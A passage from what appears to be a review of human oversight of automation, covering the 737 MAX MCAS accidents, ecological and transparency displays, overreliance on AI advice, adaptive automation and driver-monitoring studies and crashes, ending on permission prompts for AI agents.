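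Uzun and Yildiz tested this in a simulation of an F-16 fighter following a changing pitch angle, with a model in place of a human pilot. They tried working assistance and four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the unassisted pilot, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Assistance | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30% | −13% |
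| Drifting steadily | +14% | +1% |
| Frozen at one value | +8% | −1% |
| Reversed | +62% | +11% |
| Amplified 35 times | +77% | −13% |

The researchers also tested their previous method on the drifting fault. It calculated its limits from the assisted flight, so the limits moved with the fault and kept letting it through.

The limits that provide this protection also removed more than half of the benefit of assistance that worked. The protection also depends on the model, and real pilots vary more than a model with a few fixed settings. The calculation assumes that the target the pilot is trying to follow is known, but in the cup example the software had to infer it. The imaginary flight also leaves out gusts of wind, which could make the two flights differ and make good assistance look bad.

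### The Boeing 737 MAX

Uzun and Yildiz cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a related failure, in which fixed authority and faulty sensor data led the automation to intervene repeatedly. The software, MCAS, was meant to push the nose down if the wings met the air at too steep an angle, by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The original design relied on a single sensor.

MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time it acted. The pilots could interrupt and reverse the movement with a switch on the control wheel. But if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS acted again from the stabiliser's current position. Because the limit applied to each movement and not to the total, movements that the pilots did not fully reverse could add up.

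On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, a sensor was giving a false reading. According to the 2019 final report of the Indonesian accident investigators, the manuals did not tell the pilots about MCAS, the software that was pushing the nose down. The crew countered it more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were smaller, and the stabiliser moved further nose-down until the crew could no longer hold the aircraft up. All 189 people on board died.

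The crew had noticed that something was wrong and moved the stabiliser back in time, but each correction worked for only a few seconds. They had not identified the cause, so they did not use the cut-out switches that would have stopped it. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, five months later, the crew did use those switches. According to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report, the crew then could not move the stabiliser by hand. Electric power to the stabiliser later came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and 157 people died.

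The FAA required Boeing to change the software before letting the aircraft fly again in 2020. MCAS now compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show a steep angle. Its movement of the stabiliser is also limited so that pilots can keep control by pulling on the column alone.

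## Displays and explanations that show what the machine is doing

The crew of Lion Air flight 610 had switches that would have stopped MCAS, but they did not know what kept pushing the nose down. A display that showed them the cause might have helped them use those switches. Displays couple a person to a machine only through information. They can help people notice and judge an error, but they don't help someone who has no time to act or whose controls don't work.

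### Making a fault visible

In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) propose designing displays for unforeseen faults by showing the relations between readings that hold whenever the plant is working properly. A fault changes how the plant works, so it breaks at least one of these relations. Nobody knows in advance which one, so the display has to show all those that matter to the plant's goals. Designers usually choose a set of likely faults instead and display the readings that operators need to diagnose each one, which leaves out any fault the designers didn't think of.

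Suppose that water enters a tank at 6 litres per second and leaves at 4, while the level stays the same. Each reading is within its normal range, so no alarm sounds. But water can't disappear, so the readings should obey a mass balance:

rate of change of volume = inflow − outflow

The tank should be gaining 2 litres per second, so if its floor area is 10 square metres, the level should be rising by 1.2 centimetres a minute. Since it isn't, either water is escaping or a sensor is wrong. An automatic controller may have been opening the inlet to make up for a leak, which can hide a growing fault, as Bainbridge described.

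An operator who sees the inflow, outflow and level as three separate numbers has to calculate whether the level is changing as the flows imply. An ecological display could draw the inflow as a bar above the tank and the outflow as a bar below it, with a line joining their ends. The line is vertical when the flows match and leans when they differ. If the line leans while the level stays steady, the operator can see at a glance that something is wrong. In another paper, Vicente and Rasmussen contrast displays that have one indicator for each sensor with "smart instruments" that show the property the operator needs to know.

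The mass balance can't distinguish a leak from a faulty flow meter. The operator needs other relations to tell them apart, such as how much water the pump should deliver at its current power. Vicente and Rasmussen organise these relations in an abstraction hierarchy. For a process plant, it runs from the plant's purpose, through flows of mass and energy and general functions such as cooling, down to the components and their location. The operator can move up a level to see why something is there or down a level to see how it works. For example, an operator who sees that water is missing can move down to the pipes and valves that might account for it.

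The case for displays that people can read by eye instead of calculating rests partly on an experiment by Brunswik, who had people estimate size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as much as the estimates by eye, because some of the mistakes were enormous. Vicente and Rasmussen don't conclude that perception is always better, and they acknowledge that operators may not look at the right information or interpret it correctly even when it is displayed.

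### Tests with reactor crews and air traffic

*Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) tested such displays with six licensed crews in a full simulator of a boiling water reactor. Each crew worked through six scenarios, only three of which plant procedures could resolve. The turbine operators used ecological displays in some scenarios and, in others, either a computer version of the plant's original wall panels or an improved version with added graphics. An expert scored their actions against solutions written in advance.

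The ecological displays helped only in the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and only in scenarios that the procedures didn't cover. Other differences were negligible. Help at that stage is valuable because operators have no alarm to prompt them. The theory also predicted that crews would deal better with unfamiliar faults after the alarm, but they didn't. The study had only six crews, and the expert could presumably see which displays they were using, so the result needs repeating.

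In air traffic control, displays need to show the limits on safe manoeuvres. In *Ecological interface design*, Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017) used a diagram that surrounds an aircraft with a ring of all the headings and speeds it could fly. An arrow shows its present heading and speed. Each neighbouring aircraft blocks out a triangle, and if the arrow ends inside one, the two aircraft will eventually pass within 5 nautical miles of each other. The triangle's tip is at the neighbour's own velocity. Each side makes an angle of arcsin(5/distance) with the centre line, so closer aircraft produce wider triangles. The angle is 30 degrees for a neighbour 10 miles away and about 7 degrees for one 40 miles away. Controllers can therefore see every safe option and how near each threat is.

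Sixteen students and staff at Delft used the diagram to supervise automation that gave advice and carried it out after 30 seconds unless they rejected it. In some runs, one aircraft's reported position lagged 7.5 miles behind its position on the radar. This moved its triangle and opened a gap that looked safe but wasn't. Three of the four pieces of advice in those runs were wrong. Half the participants could click on a triangle to highlight its aircraft, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle.

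People with these links were significantly better at identifying the faulty aircraft and explaining the fault in complex traffic, but not in simple traffic. They also didn't reject significantly more of the wrong advice, which both groups often accepted. Accepting advice didn't always mean believing it, because participants could steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received advice. Many pressed "accept" just to get control and then did something else.

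Borst and colleagues see a dilemma in displays that show every safe option. These displays make it easier to judge the machine's advice, but they also give people more reasons to disagree with good advice. Whether that is a problem depends on the person's role. Disagreement does little harm if it leads to another safe manoeuvre, but it could do great harm if it delays an urgent correction.

A display's usefulness also depends on its sensors. Borst and colleagues describe an experiment by Reising and Sanderson in which people diagnosed faults best with an ecological display that drew on a full set of instruments. In another experiment, by Burns, people detected faults fastest when the display kept related readings apart, but diagnosed them fastest and most accurately when it put those readings together. A single design may therefore not be best for both detecting and diagnosing faults.

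### Adding a display to a steering wheel that pushes

A motor on a steering wheel can show the driver which way the software would steer, but not what other options are open. Vreugdenhil's Delft master's thesis, *Complementing Automotive Haptic Shared Control with Visual Feedback for Obstacle Avoidance* (2019), added an ecological display to haptic guidance to show those options. The display drew curves on the road ahead to show where the car was going and how sharply it could turn. A curve turned red if following it would soon take the car off the road.

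Twenty-six people drove a simulator at about 85 km/h in four ways: by hand, with the display, with the guidance, and with both. Obstacles appeared in their lane either 1.85 or 3.7 seconds ahead.

| | By hand | Display | Guidance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to the obstacle, 1.85 seconds' notice | 1.13 m | 0.99 m | 1.35 m | 1.26 m |
| Gap to the obstacle, 3.7 seconds' notice | 1.61 m | 1.50 m | 1.58 m | 1.50 m |
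| Time spent opposing the motor, 1.85 seconds' notice | – | – | 49% | 51% |
| Time spent opposing the motor, 3.7 seconds' notice | – | – | 37% | 40% |
| Acceptance as drivers rated it (1–10) | 6.4 | 7.2 | 7.6 | 8.2 |

When drivers had the display as well as the guidance, they opposed the motor slightly more of the time but did about 4 per cent less work against it with short notice and 8 per cent less with long notice. They did not respond significantly sooner. On straight stretches without obstacles, they made far fewer small steering corrections, probably because they could see from the curve where the middle of the lane was.

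Drivers also passed closer to the obstacle when they had the display. Vreugdenhil counts the larger distance to the far edge of the road as a safety benefit, but the two gaps always add up to 2.6 metres on this road, so a larger gap at the edge means a smaller one at the obstacle. Nobody hit an obstacle in any condition, so the experiment can't show which gap matters more. Vreugdenhil also suggests that drivers who see their options would be readier to overrule faulty guidance. This is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it because the guidance never failed.

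### Showing the automation's reasons and predictions

Ecological displays show the process that the machine controls, while transparency displays show the machine's own workings. A widely used model divides transparency information into three levels: the automation's goals and current actions, its reasoning, and the outcomes it predicts. On an autonomous ship, for example, the first level might show that the ship is turning right, the second that it is doing so to keep clear of a ferry, and the third that it will pass 800 metres behind the ferry in six minutes.

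*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments, more than half of them on military tasks. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without increasing workload, both when people responded to a machine's proposals and when they supervised it. But the results varied with the task, the kind of automation and how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. A later dissertation on collision avoidance by autonomous ships, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, also reports effects on awareness and performance but none on workload.

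Rajabiyazdi statistically combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This result is compatible with the other, more encouraging review, because most experiments can show effects in the same direction while the average effect remains too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Transparency helps most when it shows people the calculation behind a specific choice. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, with automated advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. A basic display showed how the system ranked the vehicles' capabilities. A fuller one also showed which conditions, such as rain, were included in the calculation and their predicted effects on each plan. With the fuller display, students used the advice more accurately, decided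 faster and reported less workload. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* similarly found that people took 13.5 seconds to make a correct decision with high transparency and 18 seconds with medium transparency.

But if the machine is usually right, agreeing with it more often can raise people's average score while making them less likely to catch its mistakes. In two earlier experiments by Tatasciore and colleagues, which the 2024 paper describes, transparency helped people distinguish right advice from wrong, but it also made them more willing to agree. Most of the improvement came from accepting more right advice, and less from rejecting wrong advice. In an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, greater transparency led people to reject less of the wrong advice and made them worse at telling right advice from wrong.

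Telling people how confident the machine is can change how often they reject its advice without making them better at recognising errors. In the 2024 experiment, some of the students saw a label with each recommendation saying that the adviser was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. When confidence was lower, students rejected more of the wrong advice but also more of the right advice, which in signal detection theory is a shift in the threshold for rejecting advice. McGuirl and Sarter had found something similar with pilots deciding how to deal with ice. Pilots who saw the system's current confidence were less prone to automation bias, but many made it a rule to disagree whenever confidence was low, even though the advice was sometimes right.

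The benefits may not extend to automation that carries out whole procedures. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* describes three experiments on plant operation. Transparency helped in the first two, where the automation ran individual components. The benefit did not appear in the third, where the automation carried out the steps of a procedure and had its own displays, possibly because operators had to follow the automation and the plant on separate displays. Transparency may also be less helpful for supervising AI agents, which work through similarly long sequences of steps.

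### Why explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

AI advisers can explain an answer in ordinary language, or highlight the words or parts of an image that supposedly led to it. These explanations can persuade people without helping them check the answer. A fluent explanation makes a wrong answer look like the work of a competent adviser, and directs attention to the evidence that supports the answer.

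*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested AI advice on tasks at which people and the AI were about equally accurate, such as judging whether a review was positive. The advice improved people's accuracy. Adding explanations did not improve it further, but made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan et al., 2025) also found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, in an experiment with 308 people using a language model. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

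Sources help because they can make checking faster. In the earlier example, where an error takes ten hours to repair, a one-minute check saves time if the machine errs more than once in 600 outputs. A check that means redoing 20 minutes of work saves time only if the machine errs more than once in 30. A source that can be read in a minute therefore makes checking worthwhile at much lower error rates. An explanation that takes as long to verify as the original task takes to do lacks this benefit, but may still make the person more confident.

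Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this reasoning in five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard enough that checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. A route through a maze is unusually easy to check, because anyone can trace it and see whether it runs into a wall. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the software's output, but a radiologist still has to work out what the patch means.

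### Making people decide first

A designer can also add features that make it harder to accept advice without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) calls these cognitive forcing functions. In the experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals and replaced an ingredient with one lower in carbohydrates. Some saw an AI's suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait for it to appear, or click to ask for it.

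The forcing functions reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations alone did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and the benefit went mainly to people who enjoy effortful thinking. A company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction could therefore choose the one that makes people check least. Permission prompts for AI agents also interrupt people, but if a click is all that's required, people don't have to form their own opinion.

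Making a decision before seeing an AI's advice doesn't always affect the result. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. The AI then summarised where the two opinions agreed and differed. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85 per cent and those who saw it second averaged 82 per cent, not a significant difference. Clinicians averaged 75 per cent with conventional resources. Because the AI alone scored 90 per cent, the trial is better evidence of how well people use good advice than of how well they resist bad advice.

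### Better than the person, worse than the machine

In that trial, the clinicians did better with AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone. In their meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found this pattern across much of the research. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured how people alone, AI alone and the two together performed on the same task.

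People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). When people were better than the AI, the combination did 0.46 better than people alone, but when the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. This is probably because people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are worse at it overrule the AI when it is right. Bainbridge expected such mistakes from operators who have to check a computer that does the job better than they do.

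Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence significantly affected these results, but the type of task did. Combining people and AI tended to reduce performance on decision tasks. It did significantly better on tasks that involved creating content, although only about a tenth of the results came from creative tasks.

The experiments appeared between 2020 and the middle of 2023, so most used much weaker AI than people have now. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more pairs will fall into the group where combining them lowered performance, unless designers find better ways to divide the work. But the meta-analysis measures average performance, and oversight often exists to catch rare, serious errors. A person who slightly lowers the average by overruling some good decisions may still be worth having if they also stop a fatal one. Experiments with a few dozen ordinary cases can't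 show whether a person would catch such an error.

### When easy to use means hard to understand

Designers often call a good interface intuitive, which can mean either that people find it easy to give commands or that they readily understand what the system is doing. Don Norman separates these two meanings in his work on design. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a system do something, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of seeing what state it is in. An interface can narrow the first gulf without narrowing the second. For example, a large button labelled "fix it" is very easy to use but gives the user no information about the fault.

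Borst and colleagues point out that ecological displays are not intuitive by default, and that people need training and a deep understanding of the work to benefit from them. A quick test with new users could therefore reject a display that would help an experienced operator notice a fault. Less effort is also not enough to show that an interface works. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and found that those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, though the survey can't show which caused which.

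The crew of the destroyer USS John S. McCain lost track of who was steering as the ship approached the Singapore Strait before dawn on 21 August 2017. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, one sailor was controlling both steering and speed. The captain saw that the sailor was having difficulty and ordered throttle control moved to a second console. During the transfer, made through touchscreens, steering control moved there too, which no one had intended.

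The helmsman's commands no longer had any effect, so he reported a loss of steering. The steering was working, but from the other console. The ship began turning to port. The captain ordered it to slow down, but the touchscreen controls for the two propellers were not linked, and the crew slowed only one, which turned the ship further. About three minutes after the transfer, the ship collided with the tanker Alnic MC, killing ten sailors.

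The investigators concluded that the design of the touchscreen controls made the crew's errors more likely. The steering was also in a backup mode that let one console take control without confirmation at the other. But they identified the probable cause as the Navy's poor oversight of the ship, which left the crew with too little training and inadequate procedures. Better displays might have shown the crew sooner which console had control, but a crew that understood the system would also have known where to look.

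In *Bring Buttons Back*, Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues (2026) cite the collision in arguing for physical controls that show the system's state. A motor inside a switch could move it whenever the automation changes the setting, as motors already move the sliders on some sound-mixing desks. People would then see the state where they change it. A button could also be harder to press while its action is unsafe. For example, the button that connects a generator to the power grid might become easier to press as the two synchronize. On a ship, a pair of levers in different positions would make it easier to see or feel that the propellers were running at different speeds.

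These controls are mainly a concept with early prototypes, and Goedicke and colleagues have not yet shown that they improve oversight. Their movements would also have to reflect the machine's actual state. During the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, an indicator light showed that the system had commanded a relief valve to close. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, but it was stuck open and losing coolant. A switch that moves by itself would mislead people in the same way if its motor followed the command instead of the valve's actual position.

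## Systems that watch the operator and adjust

A display gives a person information about the machine. Coupling can also give the machine information about the person. Sensors measure the person, and software changes the machine's behaviour in response. A car might sound a chime when its driver looks away from the road, or an aircraft might take over a routine task when its pilot has too much to do.

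### From a sensor to a response

Adaptive automation changes its share of the work while it is running, often without a command from the operator. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop of monitoring, estimation and adaptation. Sensors record signals such as the operator's gaze direction, grip, heart rate or electrical brain activity (EEG). A model estimates attention or workload from these signals, and a rule compares the estimate with a threshold. The automation can then alert the operator, do more or less of the work, or bring the system to a safe stop.

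These systems measure something about the operator, estimate the operator's state from it, and respond. Any of these steps can go wrong while the others work. A chest strap may measure a pilot's heart rate perfectly, but the heart also beats faster in a hot cockpit, so the software may mistake heat for overload. If the software correctly estimates that the pilot is overloaded but responds with a chime, it gives the pilot one more thing to deal with.

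Some adaptive systems don't measure the operator. The steering wheel that stiffened near a lane line responded to the car's position, and other systems switch at a set time or after an event such as the appearance of a hostile aircraft. These triggers are simpler to build, but they work the same way whether the operator is rested or exhausted.

### Why an accurate detector raises many false alarms

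Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera system checks a driver every ten seconds, or 360 times an hour, and that the driver is dangerously inattentive at 1 per cent of those checks. The system catches 95 per cent of the lapses and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the checks at which the driver is attentive. The chance that an alert is correct is:

(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) ≈ 0.16

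The driver would get about 18 false alerts and three correct ones an hour. Since most alerts would be false, a driver could reasonably learn to silence them without thinking.

The designer could require two flagged checks in a row before an alert. If the system's errors were independent and each lapse lasted through both checks, about 78 per cent of alerts would be correct. But the second check takes another ten seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h covers about 330 metres. The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since sunglasses that cause one error will probably cause another.

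### Handing the task back for ten minutes

People are poor at monitoring reliable automation, so one remedy is to have them do its job from time to time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in the same kind of flight simulation as the 1993 complacency experiment, and again had to catch the engine faults that the automation missed while they did other tasks by hand.

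In the experiment, one group took over the engine task from the automation after 40 minutes, did it manually for ten minutes, and then handed it back. In a second group, only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did this. A control group kept the automation throughout. *The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy collection, contains what appears to be an earlier account of the experiment, with 18 participants who were not pilots. All three groups caught about 35 per cent of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the manual period, the first two groups caught about 62 per cent, significantly more than the control group.

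The benefit did not depend on measuring the operators, because the first group switched to manual control on a fixed schedule and improved about as much as the second. According to another paper in Morrison's collection, the standard for the second group was 57 per cent, so most of its members probably fell short and had the same period of manual control as the first group.

Doing the job by hand may have restored people's habit of looking at the engine gauges. It also gave them direct experience of faults, which could have changed how often they expected them. The control group had no comparable break, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from the effect of an interruption alone.

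The improvement faded over the following blocks. In a later experiment in the same collection, people who had two periods of manual control did better overall after the first period than before it, which suggests that repetition can maintain the effect. Experienced pilots caught more failures than the other participants throughout, and they also benefited from a single manual period.

Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, did not find a lasting benefit from periodic manual control. Fifty-four students completed four 25-minute sessions, and half of them repeatedly took manual control for five minutes. They caught more faults during those periods, but not after the automation resumed. Five minutes may be too short, or the earlier result may be partly due to its small groups. Periodic manual control is a promising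 remedy for complacency, but the evidence doesn't yet show how long each period must be or how often people need one.

### More automation or less

In the 1996 experiment, people who monitored badly got less automation. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009, *Military Psychology*) tried the opposite. Operators supervised uncrewed vehicles on a crowded display while software measured how well each of them noticed changes. When an operator did poorly, the software switched on an automated aid that recognised targets.

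In both experiments, the system could change the operator's tasks when the operator missed things on the screen, but in one it added tasks and in the other it removed them. Either response can be right, because people miss things for different reasons. An operator with too many tasks needs fewer, while one who has stopped watching because the machine does it may need more. A count of missed events can't distinguish the two, so a system that relies on that count could give a bored operator even less to do.

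*Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* combines the policies by proposing to keep a person's workload within a band, with automation increasing when workload rises above the band and decreasing when it falls below. The designer then has to prevent the system from switching back and forth. For example, the software might take over a task when a workload score exceeds 60 and return it when the score falls below 60. If taking over the task lowers the score from 65 to 45, the software will immediately hand it back. If the software instead took over above 70 and returned the task below 40, it would keep the task until the operator was underused.

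Taylor (2013), in *What to Automate*, warns that changing the level of automation may temporarily lower the operator's performance. The operator has to notice the change and rearrange the remaining work, both of which are harder when overloaded. The software therefore has to predict overload as well as detect it, so that help arrives before the workload peaks.

### Who decides when to switch

When a system reassigns tasks by itself, operators can lose track of which tasks are theirs, a form of the mode confusion that has contributed to aircraft accidents. Hilburn and colleagues, also in Morrison's collection, tested whether it helps to let people choose when to switch. In some sessions, participants decided when to automate a tracking task, while in others the computer switched it on a schedule chosen by another participant, so the number and timing of switches were the same in both. Preliminary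 results suggested that performance fell as switches became more frequent, but that it fell less when people chose the switches themselves.

Vogl and colleagues found a similar advantage with 24 US Army aviators performing simulated flight tasks. When a model estimated that their workload was too high, the automation either offered to take over a task or took it without asking. When the handover was voluntary, the aviators understood the situation better across changes of control, relied on the automation more appropriately, and spent less effort checking a task it had taken over.

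In this experiment, a display showing what the automation was doing and why it had stepped in increased the aviators' workload and lowered their understanding of the situation, even though such a display is the obvious remedy for confusion. Most earlier research on transparency found no increase in workload. One possible reason for the difference is that the aviators had to read about the division of labour when they already had too much to do. Vogl and colleagues recommend leaving the explanation off by default and making it available on demand.

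With voluntary switching, people may not ask for help when they need it. In an experiment by Harris, Hancock and Arthur, also in the Navy collection, people could automate a tracking task during two 20-minute periods. They used the automation for an average of 280 seconds in the first period and 168 in the second, when they were more tired. The difference was not statistically significant, but in the second period the people who were managing their fuel worst also used the automation infrequently. A system that offers help and lets the person accept or refuse avoids some of the problems of both arrangements, but an overloaded person still has to respond to the offer.

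### Trials of physiological triggers

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. Adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and failure handling by about 0.30, and reduced workload by about 0.50. The gains were largest when the operator's state triggered changes in the automation, and smallest and least consistent when the operator's performance did, perhaps because operators feel reprimanded when a machine steps in after a mistake.

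These averages partly depend on what adaptive automation was compared with. If a study compares it with manual work, any reduction in workload might come from having automation at all, not from its adapting. None of the studies measured long-term skill retention, and the two that tested people without the automation afterwards had mixed results. The argument that adaptive automation protects against deskilling is therefore mostly theoretical.

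Vogl and colleagues recorded heart activity, pupil size and eye movements to measure the effects of the automation, not to trigger changes in it. A model of workload triggered the changes.

The estimates become less reliable outside the laboratory. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (Pereira, Ferreira and Paulo, 2026) surveys research on factory workers. In one study, models using data from wearable sensors predicted the physical fatigue of 43 workers in a real plant, but models trained on one demographic group did much worse on others. EEG equipment is intrusive, and movement disturbs its signal. Pereira and colleagues found no publicly documented and validated system that uses live sensing of workers to allocate their work and lets them respond to the changes.

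### Steering torque and cameras

People encounter operator monitoring most often in cars. With partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. The car therefore needs some way to check that the driver is doing so.

The older method of detecting a driver's hands on the steering wheel uses a torque sensor, which measures the turning force on the wheel. It can miss a hand that rests lightly on the wheel, and it can't distinguish a hand from a knee or a hanging weight. A capacitive sensor detects touch instead, so the driver doesn't have to move the wheel. Neither method measures where the driver is looking.

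A camera aimed at the driver's face comes closer to measuring attention and makes it possible to allow hands-free driving, but it needs a clear view of the eyes. In a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body, even trained analysts watching recordings could not tell where the driver was looking in about a third of the less serious alerts, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

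### How drivers adapt to alerts

That study, *Finding windows of opportunity* by Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), followed 14 people who were new to partial automation through a month with a Tesla Model 3. At the time, the car's Autopilot system monitored drivers by measuring steering torque. If it detected none, it showed an icon and a flashing blue light on the central screen. If the driver still did not respond, the car beeped once, then twice, and finally sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

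The drivers covered 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 alerts.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts that ended at the first stage, per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Alerts that escalated, per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage alert | 3.45 seconds | 3.08 seconds |
| Hands on the wheel when the alert began | 80% | 43% |

Drivers learned how long they could ignore the road before the alerts became unpleasant. The alerts trained them to nudge the wheel rather than keep watching the road. In the seconds around a first-stage alert, drivers spent more time with both hands off the wheel, and more time looking away from the road, in the last week than in the first. They also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after an alert ended.

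Many alerts were also false by the system's own standard, since the driver already had a hand on the wheel in 52 per cent of first-stage alerts with usable video. The alerts drew attention away from traffic because drivers had to look at the central screen to read them. Drivers looked towards the road 77 per cent of the time before a first-stage alert and 56 per cent of the time during it.

Few drivers reached the final lockout, and one accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so a penalty that discourages most drivers may do little for the one who most needs it. The study included only 14 drivers, 12 of them men. It had no comparison group with different alerts, so it can show that drivers adapted, but not whether they would have been more or less attentive with a different system.

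A second IIHS study, *Rinse and repeat* by Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024), followed 29 people who drove a Volvo with partial automation for four weeks. A software update during the study made the hands-on-wheel warnings escalate in colour and sound. Even with these warnings, the nine people who drove after the update were distracted more than 30 per cent of the time while using the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). These nine were chosen because they drove more on motorways, and their training emphasised the system's benefits, so the study can't show whether the new warnings helped.

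The effect on crashes is uncertain too. Longer lapses are more dangerous, so replacing them with shorter ones might help. But as IIHS points out, if lapses become frequent enough, the moments of attention between them are of little use.

### Two crashes in hands-free cars

In February and March 2024, Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crashes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both crashes happened at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

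The San Antonio driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. He repeatedly looked away from the road and glanced back too briefly to detect the stopped car. Each glance reset the timer for the distraction alert. For example, a system might sound an alert after a driver looks away for five seconds. A driver who repeatedly looks at a screen for four seconds and then at the road for half a second would never trigger it, despite looking away 89 per cent of the time. A rule that adds up the time spent looking away over the past half-minute would catch this pattern.

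The Philadelphia driver had been drinking, was probably using her phone and was travelling at 72 miles per hour in a 45 mile-per-hour work zone. The camera system could not tell whether she was looking at the road or at something in the same line of sight, so she could have held a phone there without receiving an alert. In both cases, a driver could defeat the monitoring without a special device or deliberate trick.

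A Ford spokesperson told CNN, in a report carried by KTVZ, that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That statement is compatible with the NTSB's criticism of how Ford designed the monitoring. The investigators blamed the drivers' overreliance on the automation, as well as alcohol and speed in the Philadelphia crash. They also criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 20 miles per hour.

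The NTSB can recommend rules but not impose them. In March 2026 it asked the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, to require all new cars with partial automation to have driver monitoring that minimises disengagement and misuse. It asked Ford for a system that detects accumulated short distractions, distinguishes a glance at the road from a glance at a phone, and alerts drivers through more than one sense. It said US performance standards were urgently needed, and noted that the IIHS and the European New Car Assessment Programme already used stricter tests. Under European Union rules, all new cars must warn distracted drivers from July 2026.

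Requiring alerts may achieve little if drivers can turn them off. After Tesla updated its cars' software in a recall to add more warnings, the US regulator found that some of the changes were optional and that drivers could reverse them, according to CarExpert's *study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*.

### What a camera cannot measure

A driver can look straight at a stopped car while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues point out that no system on the market can determine what a driver is thinking, so the car has to infer attention from behaviour. Gaze monitoring can make a driver more likely to see a hazard, but it doesn't help the driver predict how the automation will respond to it.

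A system could test a driver's understanding more directly by asking questions or by checking whether the driver looks at a hazard as it develops. Questions would distract the driver. Checking the driver's gaze requires the car to detect the hazard first, so this method would fail when the car misses a hazard, which is when it most needs the driver.

Constant monitoring can also harm the person being monitored. A camera that checks for drowsiness records a face for hours, and a heart-rate sensor may reveal an illness. An employer could use a record of fatigue to arrange a break or to justify a dismissal. Pereira and colleagues found that workers almost never take part in the decisions that adaptive systems make about their tasks. Processing the data inside the machine and deleting it quickly would reduce the risk of misuse, but investigators need some of the same data after a crash. The NTSB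 wants cars to record driver alerts and system faults, which is much less intrusive than keeping video of the driver.

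## Approving the actions of AI agents, and rules that require a human check

Many AI agents stop to ask for the user's approval, whereas a car that monitors its driver has to infer from a camera whether the driver is paying attention. For example, a coding agent might propose a command that deletes a folder, and the command runs only if the user approves it. This permission prompt puts a human in the loop in the strict sense, because the user has authority over every action the agent asks about.

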